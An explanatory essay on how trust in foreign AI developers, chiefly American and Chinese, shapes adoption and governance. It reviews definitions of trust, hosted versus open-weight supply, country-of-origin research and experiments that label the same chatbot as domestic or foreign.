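# Trust in Foreign AI Developers and Its Effect on Adoption and Governance

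## What it means to trust a foreign AI developer

Most countries use artificial intelligence (AI) from foreign companies, chiefly in the United States and China. A developer's home country is the one where it has its headquarters and whose law binds it first. A host country is one where people use a foreign developer's AI. People in host countries have little say over how foreign developers train their models or what home governments ask of those developers, yet they share medical questions, company secrets and government paperwork with the models.

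Governments have begun to treat choosing an AI supplier as taking a side between the United States and China. By September 2026, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), over two dozen countries and the European Union had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Another 29 countries had joined a rival Chinese grouping that promotes freely downloadable models. Membership does not show whether anyone in those countries trusts the companies concerned, which depends a good deal on what "trust" means.

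### Trust as accepted vulnerability

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, gives a widely used definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose, so a doctor needs it to paste a real patient's notes into a chatbot, but not to type in an invented case out of curiosity.

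The expectation has two parts. Competence trust, which some studies call cognitive or functionality trust, is the belief that a system or company can do the job. Goodwill trust is the belief that it means well and shares one's interests, and it overlaps with what other studies call affective or human-like trust. Mayer and colleagues distinguish ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, combines benevolence and integrity under "alignment", which is close to goodwill trust. People can easily have one kind of trust without the other, for example if they think a Chinese model is brilliant but fear its developer, or think their national university means well but its model is poor.

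Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as goodwill beyond the profit motive, a standard few AI developers would meet with customers at home, let alone abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a weaker standard from Russell Hardin, who holds that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep the relationship going. The objection to Hardin is that someone can keep a relationship going while ignoring interests we would insist on if we knew what was happening, which makes them reliable at most. A foreign developer's wish to keep a large customer is a real reason to expect decent service, but a weak one where the customer cannot see what the developer does or where the developer's home government wants something else.

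Trust also involves a specific expectation, in the form "A trusts B to do X." *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls X a "contract" and argues that discussing trust in AI makes sense only if the contract is specified. A survey that asks whether people trust Chinese AI doesn't specify X, so respondents may be thinking of translating a menu or of storing their medical records. The paper also distinguishes distrust from the absence of trust. Someone who distrusts a developer believes it may act against their interests, whereas someone who has never heard of the developer has no belief either way.

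### Trustworthiness, reliance, adoption and legitimacy

Trust in a developer is an attitude people hold, which is different from whether the developer is trustworthy. People can trust a company that does not deserve it and distrust one that does, so a poll about trust is not evidence of how a developer behaves.

Reliance is a behaviour, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that people can rely on a system with little or no trust in it. Mayer and colleagues had made much the same point about cooperation, noting that people go along with a party they distrust when an outside power will punish it for cheating or when they have no alternative. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by how people react to failure. People feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks.

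Manzini and colleagues also describe a middle state, confidence, which is a kind of assured reliance based more on laws, certificates and professional rules than on anyone's motives. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's character can still have confidence in the hospital. This state matters a great deal across borders because many of the courts and inspectors that would support confidence in a foreign developer are in another country.

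People can adopt an AI product for reasons other than trust in its developer, such as price. Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, is built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. For newer work, its developer turned to Google's Gemma, which needs less computing power and can run on phones. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, cites this example to caution against treating the popularity of Chinese models among African developers as evidence that they are choosing China. The same caution applies to treating it as evidence of trust.

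Legitimacy is the general acceptance that an organisation's power and conduct are proper, and it is also different from trust. For example, a doctor may trust an American model with a diagnosis and still object to an American company holding so much power over a health service.

Research on public opinion often blurs these distinctions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that writers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The papers used the word "trust" more than a hundred times on average, though only about a tenth of them were specifically about trust.

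### Who trusts whom

"Trusting Chinese AI" or "trusting American AI" can mean trusting the model, the company that developed it, the company whose computers run it, or the developer's home government and its regulator.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a model, since software has no motives and makes no commitments. Manzini and colleagues answer that people can trust a model in a derived sense, through those who designed and checked it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) similarly locates an AI system's benevolence in the purposes for which people created it. A buyer can test a model's competence directly, by giving it a few hundred questions with known answers. But to trust in goodwill, the buyer has to trust the people behind the model, and has much less evidence about their intentions.

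A test result can also become outdated if the developer keeps control of the assistant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that developers keep revising an assistant's behaviour, memory and persona after users have come to depend on it. Trusting such a service therefore includes trusting its future versions.

The company that runs the model may be the developer, a cloud provider from a third country or a local firm. Others may have handled the model before it reached that company. Hugging Face (2026), which operates the main website for sharing open models, reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers are individuals or small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. A hospital that installs one of these copies is trusting a person or group it doesn't know, as well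 as the original developer, such as Alibaba or Google. It is also trusting the developer's home government, which can give the developer orders, and that government's regulator, which may or may not care what happens to users abroad.

Users, firms that buy AI, and governments are on the other side, and each faces different risks. A user risks bad advice and lost privacy, but can often switch to another chatbot in a minute. A firm that has built a product on a foreign model is accountable to its customers and may need months to switch. A government buys AI too, but it also writes the rules and chooses for people who had no part in the decision. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system, where the loan officer risks a borrower's default and the applicant, who did not choose the system, risks an unfair refusal.

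Trust can also pass from one party to another. Biały and colleagues observe that trust in diagnostic AI may come from trust in the healthcare system around it. For example, a patient may accept a foreign model's advice because a familiar nurse read it out.

### Three forms of supply

The risks of using foreign AI depend at least as much on its form as on the developer's nationality. It can be a chatbot run abroad, a model that local software accesses through a programming interface, or a file that someone downloads and runs at home.

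A chatbot sends the user's words to servers that the developer owns or rents, where the developer can see them. The developer also decides which version of the model answers, which subjects it avoids and whether the service stays open in the user's country. American companies dominate chatbot use. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, cites the analytics company Similarweb's finding that OpenAI's ChatGPT received 55.7% of worldwide web traffic to generative AI sites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%. The count omits phone apps, but Sensor Tower's figures for assistant apps at the end of May show the same three leading, with every other company below 5%.

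A programming interface lets a firm, such as a bank or a clinic, build a product that sends requests to a model. The product's users may never learn whose model it uses. The firm usually has a contract and can sometimes choose where the model runs, because a cloud company may run it in a data centre inside the host country. This keeps the data in the country but does not put the model under local control, and the cloud company may itself be foreign. Munga notes that providers of closed models also control how far customers can adapt them.

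Market shares for this form depend heavily on where they are measured. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, the Chinese share of use rose from under 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026, CNN reports, but OpenRouter's customers are not representative of customers worldwide. Among American enterprises, by contrast, three providers account for about 88% of use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an article arguing for open models by an employee of the AI company Reflection.

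Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and run the model on their own machines. Nothing the user types needs to leave those machines, and nobody abroad can switch the copy off. The user can also retrain it for a local language. But the user is still exposed to whatever the developer's training put into the model, and has limited means of checking it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. The user also needs hardware and engineers, and becomes responsible for keeping the system safe.

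China leads in open models. The Decoder reports that Chinese models accounted for 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and American ones for 27.9%, while Britain, Germany and France together had under 6%. Munga counts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, against 83,000 from Google's models; Alibaba's own figure for Qwen, reported by Fortune (2026), is twice as high. Developers in South Korea build on foreign models even though the country has strong AI companies of its own. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3% of the models South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but the figures come from a South Korean think tank's study. The gap in quality between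 open and closed models is modest, with Mozilla estimating that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

American AI mostly reaches the world as a hosted service, while Chinese AI is often released as models that users can download and run themselves. A comparison of trust in the two countries' AI may therefore really be a comparison of these two forms of supply. The same Chinese model exposes a user to quite different risks in its developer's app than on the user's own server.

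### A health ministry's choice

An invented example helps to keep these distinctions clear. The health ministry of a middle-income country wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics. A nurse will describe a patient's symptoms in the local language, and the assistant will suggest questions and treatments and write up the visit for the patient's record.

The ministry has three offers. An American company would provide API access to its closed model, hosted on servers abroad. A local contractor would install a Chinese open-weight model in the ministry's own data centre. The national university offers a smaller model that it trained itself. In a trial on past cases, senior doctors accept 92% of the American model's answers, 87% of the Chinese model's and 74% of the university's.

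The ministry's officials have five worries, and no offer is free of them.

| Worry | American service | Chinese open-weight model | Domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying: outsiders read patients' records | Records go abroad, where the company and perhaps its government could read them | Records stay in the ministry's data centre, unless the contractor or the surrounding software leaks them | Records stay in the country, if the university can secure its servers |
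| Cut-off: the assistant stops working | The company or its government can end access at once | The installed copy keeps running, but improved versions may not follow | The university's budget may run out |
| Slanted answers: the advice serves someone else's interests or outlook | The company can change the model after the ministry has tested it | The model stays as tested, but nobody outside the developer knows all of what it learned from | The ministry can ask to see the training data, though a domestic model may flatter the government |
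| Poor local fit: the model misreads the language, the diseases or the drugs in stock | The ministry can adapt it only as far as the company allows | The ministry can retrain it, given skilled staff | It knows the language best and medicine least |
| No redress: a patient comes to harm and nobody answers for it | There is a contract with a rich company, perhaps under foreign law | The developer has signed nothing, so only the contractor is answerable | Local courts have power over the university, which has little money |

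Concern about poor local fit is about trust in the developer's competence, and more testing can largely settle it. Concern about spying is mainly about trust in the goodwill of the company and, just as much, of its home government. The same is true of a deliberate cut-off, though the clinics would also lose service if the supplier went bankrupt. A slanted answer could be intentional or the result of careless training, and the nurse reading it could not tell which. Redress matters once trust in the developer has failed, so it depends on confidence in courts and contracts.

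When an official says only that the ministry does not trust Chinese AI developers, it is unclear whether the concern is spying or slanted output. Running the model locally removes most of the risk of spying but does much less to reduce slant.

Refusing both foreign offers also has a downside. Manzini and colleagues warn that misplaced distrust can deprive people of useful services and widen inequality. In the ministry's trial, the university's model trails the American one by 18 percentage points. Over 100,000 consultations with one answer each, clinics without a senior doctor would receive 18,000 more answers that a senior doctor would have rejected.

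## What a product's country of origin tells its buyers

Marketing researchers call it a country-of-origin effect when knowing which country a product comes from changes how people rate it or whether they choose it. *Advancing the country image construct*, a review article, credits Robert Schooler with first demonstrating the effect, in a 1965 experiment in which people gave different ratings to products that differed only in their stated origin. By 2006 there were well over a thousand publications on the subject.

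The label doesn't change the product, so the difference in ratings must come from what people believe or feel about the country. A buyer might give a low rating because they expect poor workmanship, want to protect jobs at home, or hate the country.

### Halo and summary

In a 1989 paper, the marketing scholar C. Min Han distinguished two ways in which a country's image can affect a buyer. In the halo account, a buyer who doesn't know a product uses the country's image to infer what its features are like, and those beliefs shape the buyer's overall opinion of it. For example, a shopper who sees an unfamiliar Swiss drill supposes that Swiss firms are precise, infers that the drill is well made, and likes it for that reason.

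In the summary account, buyers form their image of a country's products from experience. Someone who has owned three Japanese cars that all started every morning condenses that experience into "Japanese cars are reliable." They then apply that belief directly to the next Japanese car, and no longer think about gearboxes and rust.

Halos and summaries respond differently to evidence. A halo is a guess, so facts about the product should weaken it. Because a summary already rests on facts about past products, one good review is unlikely to overturn it, and a buyer who relies on it may be slow to notice that newer products are better or worse.

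A country's good reputation for one kind of product may also not extend to others. *Testing the Role of Country Image in Consumer Choice Behaviour* (Han, 1990) tested the halo view further and found that country image affected purchase intentions and people's ratings of particular features. Its results did not support the idea that a country's image in one product category spreads to its other products. *Country-of-origin effects on consumer product evaluations* (Verlegh, 2001), a doctoral thesis, found that a country's perceived competence influenced beliefs about its technological goods but not its food, while its climate and landscape influenced beliefs about its food but not its technology. A reputation for wine does not help a country sell software, and even a reputation for good cars may not help much.

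Buyers rely on origin most when they are paying little attention. Verlegh (2006), in *The Psychology of Country-of-Origin Effects*, describes an experiment on tomato advertisements with more than 700 German consumers. Germans at the time had a low opinion of Dutch tomatoes, which they called "water bombs", and a higher opinion of Spanish ones. Participants preferred the Spanish tomatoes, and the gap was wider among those who took less interest in the advertisement. Those who took more interest reacted badly to stronger claims for the Dutch tomatoes. Origin affected how much they believed the seller as well as what they thought of the product. Buyers may likewise doubt a company from a distrusted country when it promises that its product is safe.

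### Loyalty to home products

A buyer can think a foreign product is excellent and still refuse it on principle. In 1987 Terence Shimp and Subhash Sharma called this consumer ethnocentrism, the belief that buying foreign goods is wrong because it harms the domestic economy, puts people out of work and is unpatriotic. They measured it with the CETSCALE, a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "A real American should always buy American-made products." Another item, also unrelated to quality, is that Americans should avoid foreign products because they hurt American business and cause unemployment. Shimp and Sharma found stronger ethnocentrism in regions and industries where foreign competition threatened jobs, which is consistent with a motive of economic protection.

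Ethnocentrism does affect judgments of quality, however. *Consumer ethnocentrism on product judgment and willingness to buy*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combined 60 effects from 15,585 people. More ethnocentric people thought better of domestic products and were more willing to buy them. They also thought worse of foreign products, but were no less willing to buy them. This is surprising, because ethnocentric consumers think buying foreign goods is wrong. One possible explanation is that ethnocentrism mainly makes people favour domestic products, and so has little effect where no suitable one exists.

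Domestic advantage, the extra trust or preference a product gets for being from the user's own country, has sources besides economic worry. Verlegh's thesis distinguishes ethnocentrism from national identification, the wish to think well of one's own nation. Each independently increased people's willingness to buy domestic products, but there was limited evidence that either reduced their willingness to buy foreign ones. National identification varies with the occasion, and many people feel it more strongly while watching their national football team.

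Consumers' preference for domestic products also seems to vary with the economy. Hampson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence and country*, surveyed American consumers and ran two experiments in China. Greater confidence about the economy strengthened people's national identity, which in turn increased this preference. This suggests that protecting jobs isn't the only motive, since that motive might be expected to grow stronger in bad times. When confidence was low, "buy local" appeals to the consumer's own interests helped sustain the preference, but only for products typical of the country, such as Chinese herbal tea. Such appeals may therefore do little for domestic chatbots, which few countries could describe as typical products.

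Consumers in some places prefer foreign products to domestic ones. Verlegh's 2006 review cites research in which consumers in developing economies rated domestic products below foreign ones, and other studies that found admiration for Western goods in Turkey and India. Owning a foreign product can be a way to join a higher-status group. Developers of a national AI model therefore can't count on a domestic advantage, particularly in countries where people have learned to expect foreign versions of most products to be better.

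### Hostility towards a particular country

Ethnocentrism is an objection to foreign goods in general, whereas animosity is hostility towards one country over a past or present conflict. Klein, Ettenson and Morris studied animosity in *The animosity model of foreign product purchase* (1998) by asking Chinese consumers about Japan and Japanese products. They chose Nanjing, where Japanese troops had massacred civilians in the Second World War. Over 60% of the people surveyed there had medium or strong negative feelings about Japan, according to *Modified Animosity Model* (Jin and Furukawa, 2006).

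The researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once, to separate the effect of hostility from the effects of ethnocentrism and perceived product quality. More hostile consumers were less willing to buy Japanese products, regardless of how good they thought the products were. This effect remained after the researchers accounted for ethnocentrism, and it was not limited to one generation.

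*Us versus them, or us versus everyone?* (Klein, 2002), a study of American views of Japan, found that animosity was related to choices between foreign products, such as a Japanese one and a South Korean one, while ethnocentrism was related to choices between domestic and foreign products. This distinction is useful for AI because many countries have no strong domestic model, so the practical choice is between an American one and a Chinese one. Ethnocentrism gives a Brazilian or Kenyan buyer no reason to prefer either, but animosity towards Washington or Beijing would. Klein found these effects even though Americans were not very angry with Japan, so animosity can matter without strong anger over an event such as a massacre.

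Later research has weakened the claim that hostility does not affect judgments of quality. A South Korean study of attitudes to Japan matched the Nanjing result, but Jewish Israelis who felt hostile to Arab Israelis also thought less of their products. *Consequences of Consumer Animosity*, a meta-analysis, found that, overall, animosity is associated with lower judgments of quality, and that these lower judgments account for part of its effect on willingness to buy.

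The kind of hostility may explain the disagreement. Antonetti, Manika and Katsikeas (2019), in *Why consumer animosity reduces product quality perceptions*, separated anger and fear from contempt and disgust in Chinese consumers' feelings about Japan. Contempt and disgust accounted for the whole effect on how consumers judged the quality of Japanese products, as well as for their avoidance of those products and readiness to criticise them to others. The paper points out that people may see a threatening country as highly competent, and so expect its products to be good. If that holds for AI, people who fear China or the United States as a rival could rate that country's models highly and still not want them.

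People who are hostile to a country may still buy its products. Jin and Furukawa note that young Chinese people carried Japanese cameras to anti-Japanese demonstrations in 2005. They argue that earlier research had neglected social pressure. One student they interviewed had bought a Japanese phone because it was cheap, but many classmates commented on it, and the student planned to choose another country's brand next time. Jin and Furukawa also surveyed Chinese consumers about Japanese cars and cosmetics. In a model that included social pressure, animosity affected willingness to buy only indirectly.

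The effect on sales is sometimes large and quick. Antonetti and colleagues cite a 35% fall in sales of Japanese cars in China in 2012, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. Neighbours can see a car parked in the street but mostly can't see which chatbot someone uses on a phone, so social pressure may affect private use of foreign AI less than it affects a ministry's public contract.

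### How large the effect is

Peterson and Jolibert (1995), in *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects*, pooled 1,520 effect sizes from 69 studies. They used omega-squared, which estimates the share of the variation in people's answers that the country label explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average was 0.30 for perceived quality and reliability, and 0.19 for purchase intentions.

*A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research* (Verlegh and Steenkamp, 1999) also found that country of origin has a larger effect on perceived quality than on purchase intentions or general attitudes to the product. This makes sense because rating a product poorly in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, while a decision to buy also depends on price and the available alternatives. Even people who say they intend to buy a product don't always do so. A poll in which people rate Chinese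 or American AI poorly is therefore weak evidence that they will avoid it.

Verlegh and Steenkamp found no difference in the country-of-origin effect between industrial buyers and ordinary consumers. This is a reason not to assume that the officials who buy AI for governments are less susceptible to it because they are professionals with specifications and budgets. Verlegh and Steenkamp also found that differences in economic development were an important factor in the effect, which fits the idea that people use a country's wealth to guess the quality of its goods.

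These averages probably overstate how much origin matters in a shop. Many studies told participants where a product came from and little else. Peterson and Jolibert found larger effects in these single-cue studies than in those that gave other information too, and larger effects when people read a description of the product than when they had it in front of them. Someone who knows only that a radio is Brazilian has to judge it by their opinion of Brazil or refuse to answer, and may also guess what the experiment is about.

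There is also an arithmetical reason why a label's share of variation is larger in single-cue studies. Suppose that a label contributes 3 units of variation to people's ratings and differences in personal taste contribute 7. The label's share is 3 out of 10, or 0.30. If the researchers also vary the price and the warranty, adding another 10 units, the label affects ratings as much as before, but its share falls to 3 out of 20, or 0.15. The share measures how important the label is relative to whatever else the researchers allowed to vary, which in a single-cue study is very little.

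In *Impact of Country of Origin on Product Evaluations*, Johansson, Douglas and Nonaka (1985) asked people in the United States and Japan about American, Japanese and German cars. The study was an early attempt to estimate the influence of origin together with that of a product's other attributes, rather than on its own. They chose cars partly because they expected people to know where each model came from.

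### Whether buyers know the origin

That expectation would be unreliable for many products. In everyday life, a product's origin can affect buyers only if they notice or remember it, whereas experimenters tell participants the origin. *Fifty Years of Empirical Research on Country-of-Origin Effects on Consumer Behavior* (2016), another meta-analysis, lists doubts about how accurately consumers know origins among the reasons researchers still disagree about whether the effect matters. The marketing scholar Jean-Claude Usunier has argued that academic interest in the subject far exceeds its relevance to consumers and companies.

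Verlegh's 2006 review defends that relevance with a small survey of 77 students in Rotterdam, who named the country they most associated with each of fifteen leading brands. All of them placed Microsoft in the United States and Mercedes in Germany. But only 43% connected Samsung with South Korea, and almost as many thought of Japan. Only 35% connected Nescafé with Switzerland, and the students named thirteen different countries for it. The brands were among the world's most valuable and the students were taking a course in consumer behaviour, so the general public probably knows even less about where lesser brands come from.

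Origin still matters when buyers get it wrong, because a buyer who believes that Samsung is Japanese may react to Japan. Companies exploit such mistakes. Verlegh gives the examples of Kenwood, a Japanese electronics brand with an English-sounding name, and Reebok, an American brand that put a British flag on its shoes.

A product can also have more than one country of origin. Thakor and Lavack (2003), in *Effect of perceived brand origin associations on consumer perceptions of quality*, ran two experiments with real brands and found that the country of manufacture did not affect how people judged quality when they also knew the owner's home country. Buyers who are hostile to a country may also focus on who owns the brand. Jin and Furukawa observe that Chinese boycotts targeted Japanese brands even when Chinese workers had made the goods in China. By analogy, an American AI company that opens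 a data centre abroad may still be seen as American, although the data centre could reassure people whose specific concern is where their data goes.

### From drills and cars to AI

The halo account should apply well to AI, since people often cannot judge an answer without already knowing the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction cannot easily check the reply, and may judge it by their impression of the country where the chatbot was made. Buyers who run proper tests should rely less on the country of origin. The health ministry in the earlier example has its own trial results for the Chinese model, so it has little reason to infer the model's competence from its opinion of Chinese industry.

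Experience with a product should also weaken the effect of its country of origin. In Tse and Lee's *Removing Negative Country Images*, a strong brand overrode the disadvantage of assembly in a country with a poor image, and the origin of a product's components stopped mattering once people had used it. Regular users of a Chinese AI model have this kind of experience, so they should care less about its origin than people who have only read about it, at least when they judge how well it works.

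But a chatbot's good answers reveal little about what its developer does with users' questions. Most of this research measured whether people thought a product was good and whether they would buy it, so it is much more informative about competence trust than about goodwill trust. The hostile consumers in Nanjing resented what Japan had done, but nothing in the study suggests that they expected their televisions to spy on them. Someone can avoid a foreign chatbot for fear of surveillance without being hostile, ethnocentric or doubtful about its quality. The averages of 0.30 and 0.19 do not measure how much that fear matters.

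The developer of a hosted AI service controls it remotely, which creates a difficulty that buyers of drills and older cars did not have. Three reliable cars are decent evidence about a fourth from the same maker, and the maker cannot alter the three already sold. A year of good experience with a hosted AI service is partly experience with versions that no longer exist. The developer's nationality may therefore stay relevant long after users have stopped judging quality by it. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is more like a car, because the developer cannot change it remotely.

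AI also differs from many products in that people can easily use more than one. A household usually buys one washing machine, so if it chooses the domestic brand, the foreign one loses a sale. Many chatbots are free to try, and a person can use a national model for official letters and an American one for programming. A domestic advantage could therefore appear in surveys and in downloads of the national model without reducing the use of foreign ones.

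Many AI products have no label telling users where the underlying model was developed. In South Korea, where many developers build on Chinese models, some people may favor a product because they think it is domestic, even though its base model is Chinese. The developers or ministries that choose the base model usually know its origin, so any country-of-origin effect is more likely to influence them than the product's users.

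Experiments that label an AI as domestic or foreign tell every participant its origin, which removes this uncertainty. Those that offer little other information also repeat the single-cue design, and probably exaggerate how much the label would matter to someone who could see the price, compare test results and try the assistant for a week.

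## Experiments that label an AI as domestic or foreign

Experimenters can isolate the effect of an AI's nationality by giving everyone the same model and telling some people it is domestic and others it is foreign. If they assign the labels at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the label. Surveys about real products are harder to interpret, because a Chinese chatbot and an American one differ in much more than nationality.

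### The same chatbot as American and as Chinese

In an April 2026 experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models...*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had American adults read about a newly released model, described as either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and all participants then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

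Before the conversation, participants rated how much they trusted the model. The questionnaire separated trust in its competence from trust in its goodwill, which covered its integrity and whether it was likely to care about people's well-being. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with either a political statement, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or a non-political one, that social media makes people stupid. The model then argued against each participant's view for three rounds, and participants rated the statement again. The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country, leaving 403. The results therefore describe people who noticed the label, and users of real products may not notice it.

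People who read about the Chinese model reported less goodwill trust than those who read about the American one (Cohen's d = 0.26). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With a gap of 0.26, a random person from the American-label group would report more goodwill trust than a random person from the Chinese-label group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Competence trust was almost identical in the two groups.

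This effect is small compared with those in older research on country of origin. The label explained under 2% of the variation in goodwill trust and practically none in competence trust, whereas Peterson and Jolibert found an average of 30% for perceived quality. The difference is surprising because participants knew little about the model besides its nationality, and origin usually has larger effects when people have little other information. One possible reason is that each participant saw only one model and had nothing to compare it with. Another is that Americans may already consider China good at technology, even if they see it as a rival.

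The conversations moved the average participant from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 is full agreement with the model's side, and the label did not significantly affect the size of this shift. Another AI model, without access to the label, rated the position expressed in each of the participants' 1,209 replies. By these ratings, participants moved toward the first model's side at about the same rate under both labels. Only ten replies disparaged the AI or its origin, six from people who thought it was Chinese and four from people who thought it was American.

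### How much the null result rules out

A study with too few participants can miss a real effect, so a statistically insignificant difference does not show that a label has no effect. Liu and colleagues therefore added two other kinds of analysis.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the effects of the American and Chinese labels differed by less than d = 0.28, the smallest effect the study had enough participants to detect reliably. They tested two claims, that the true difference was at least 0.28 in favour of the American label and that it was at least 0.28 in favour of the Chinese one. For attitude change, they could reject both (p = .037, below the usual threshold of .05), so the difference was probably smaller than 0.28 in either direction.

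The margin is fairly wide, though. The average shift of 10.4 points corresponds to d = 0.59, so a d of 0.28 is about 5 points. The test rules out a label effect of 5 points or more, nearly half the average shift, but not one of 2 or 3 points. Even the gap in goodwill trust, at 0.26, is smaller than the margin.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For attitude change, it was 12 in favour of no effect, so the results were 12 times as probable if the label had no effect as if it had one. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 92% confident that the label had no effect. For competence trust, the factor was 20, the highest value the researchers' approximation can produce with 403 participants. The approximation is based on the assumption that a large effect is quite plausible, so it tends to favour "no effect" when the real effect is small.

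The evidence is weaker for the political topic, where one might expect a rival's label to matter most. The Bayes factor was only 3.5, which would take someone from even odds to about 78% confidence, and the group was too small for the equivalence test to be conclusive. An exploratory analysis also found that, among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese model, those with more goodwill trust in it changed their minds less. The researchers suggest that people who credit a rival's AI with sincere intentions may start to wonder whose interests those intentions serve, but they treat this as a hypothesis for later work.

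The conversations also gave participants little reason for suspicion. GPT-4o argued politely, and China has no obvious stake in either topic, as it would in Taiwan or trade. Participants did not encounter the style or emphases of a model trained in China. Liu and colleagues conclude that telling people where an AI comes from may offer weak protection against foreign influence campaigns. Their experiment supports this for short, civil conversations but provides little evidence about chatbots that lie or argue for their home country's interests.

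### Content about one's own country

People may think an AI's nationality matters only for some tasks. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026) reports four studies of whether consumers adopt content written by a domestic or a foreign AI. Consumers were more likely to adopt the domestic AI's content when it was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. For example, a Spanish traveller might prefer a Spanish model's guide to Seville over an American model's, but be equally happy with either model's guide to Kyoto.

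This pattern is evidence against ethnocentrism as the main explanation, because someone who objects to foreign products on principle should prefer the domestic AI on every topic. The researchers attribute the preference to a belief that domestic AI is better at handling domestic matters. This is a narrow halo effect, in which people infer competence from nationality only for domestic topics. The inference can be wrong, since a large foreign model may write more accurately about Seville than a small Spanish one.

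The domestic advantage shrank when there was an effort to localise the foreign AI. This makes sense if people mainly doubt the AI's local knowledge, because localisation addresses that doubt. In the health ministry example, the American company might reassure nurses by adapting its model to the local language and the drugs in stock. But the finding is no reason to think localisation would also reassure someone who fears that the company will pass patients' records to its government.

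Shen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the American experiment, in which the label did not affect competence trust. The results are compatible if people think an AI's nationality affects its local knowledge but not its general ability. The American participants read about a model for education, customer service and creative writing, and rated its general competence. If they had rated its likely knowledge of American tax law, the Chinese label might have lowered their ratings.

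### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. Each person rated two real products, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and ChatGPT, on five-point scales. DeepSeek led by 0.08 points on competence trust (d = 0.13) and by 0.26 points on affective trust (d = 0.38). As in the American experiment, the domestic product had a larger advantage on the measure closer to goodwill. Affective trust is only a rough measure of goodwill, however, because people were asked both whether they would share their feelings and ideas with the chatbot and whether they would be upset if the service stopped for an upgrade, which may only mean that they depend on it.

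The researchers also asked respondents whether they trusted the Chinese government and the Communist Party, including on AI policy. They then estimated trust in each chatbot for people one standard deviation below the average on this measure ("low") and one above it ("high").

| Type of trust in the chatbot | Trust in institutions | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | -0.02 |
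| Competence | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People with high trust in Chinese institutions trust both DeepSeek and the foreign chatbot, ChatGPT, more than people with low institutional trust do. Their competence trust is 0.45 points higher for DeepSeek and 0.24 points higher for ChatGPT, while their affective trust is 0.48 points higher for DeepSeek and 0.14 points higher for ChatGPT. DeepSeek's lead is therefore larger among people with high institutional trust, by 0.21 points on competence trust and 0.34 points on affective trust.

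These figures fit poorly with the paper's suggestion that people who distrust domestic institutions may find foreign models more appealing because of their independence, because such people rated ChatGPT lower than other respondents did. "Low" trust here means about 2.9 on the five-point scale, just below the midpoint, so the estimates provide little evidence about people who strongly distrust the government.

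A survey of real products cannot isolate the effect of the label, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in style, how well they use Chinese and how easy they are to access. People in mainland China generally need a virtual private network or an unofficial copy to use ChatGPT, so some may prefer DeepSeek because it is easier to access. If nationality added 0.10 points to DeepSeek's affective lead and easier access added 0.16, the survey would show a lead of 0.26, the same as if nationality accounted for all of it.

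The connection with institutional trust is some evidence that nationality matters, since ChatGPT is about equally hard to reach whatever a person thinks of the government. But people who trust the government may be less willing to get around its restrictions, and so less familiar with ChatGPT. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

Respondents had to have used at least one domestic and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, but not necessarily DeepSeek and ChatGPT, so some may have rated a chatbot they hardly knew. The same rule excluded people who avoid foreign AI altogether, which probably made the domestic lead look smaller. The sample was also young and included many students. The printed questionnaire asks about the Party and the government first, then DeepSeek, then ChatGPT. If everyone answered in that order, thinking about the government may have influenced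 how they rated the chatbots.

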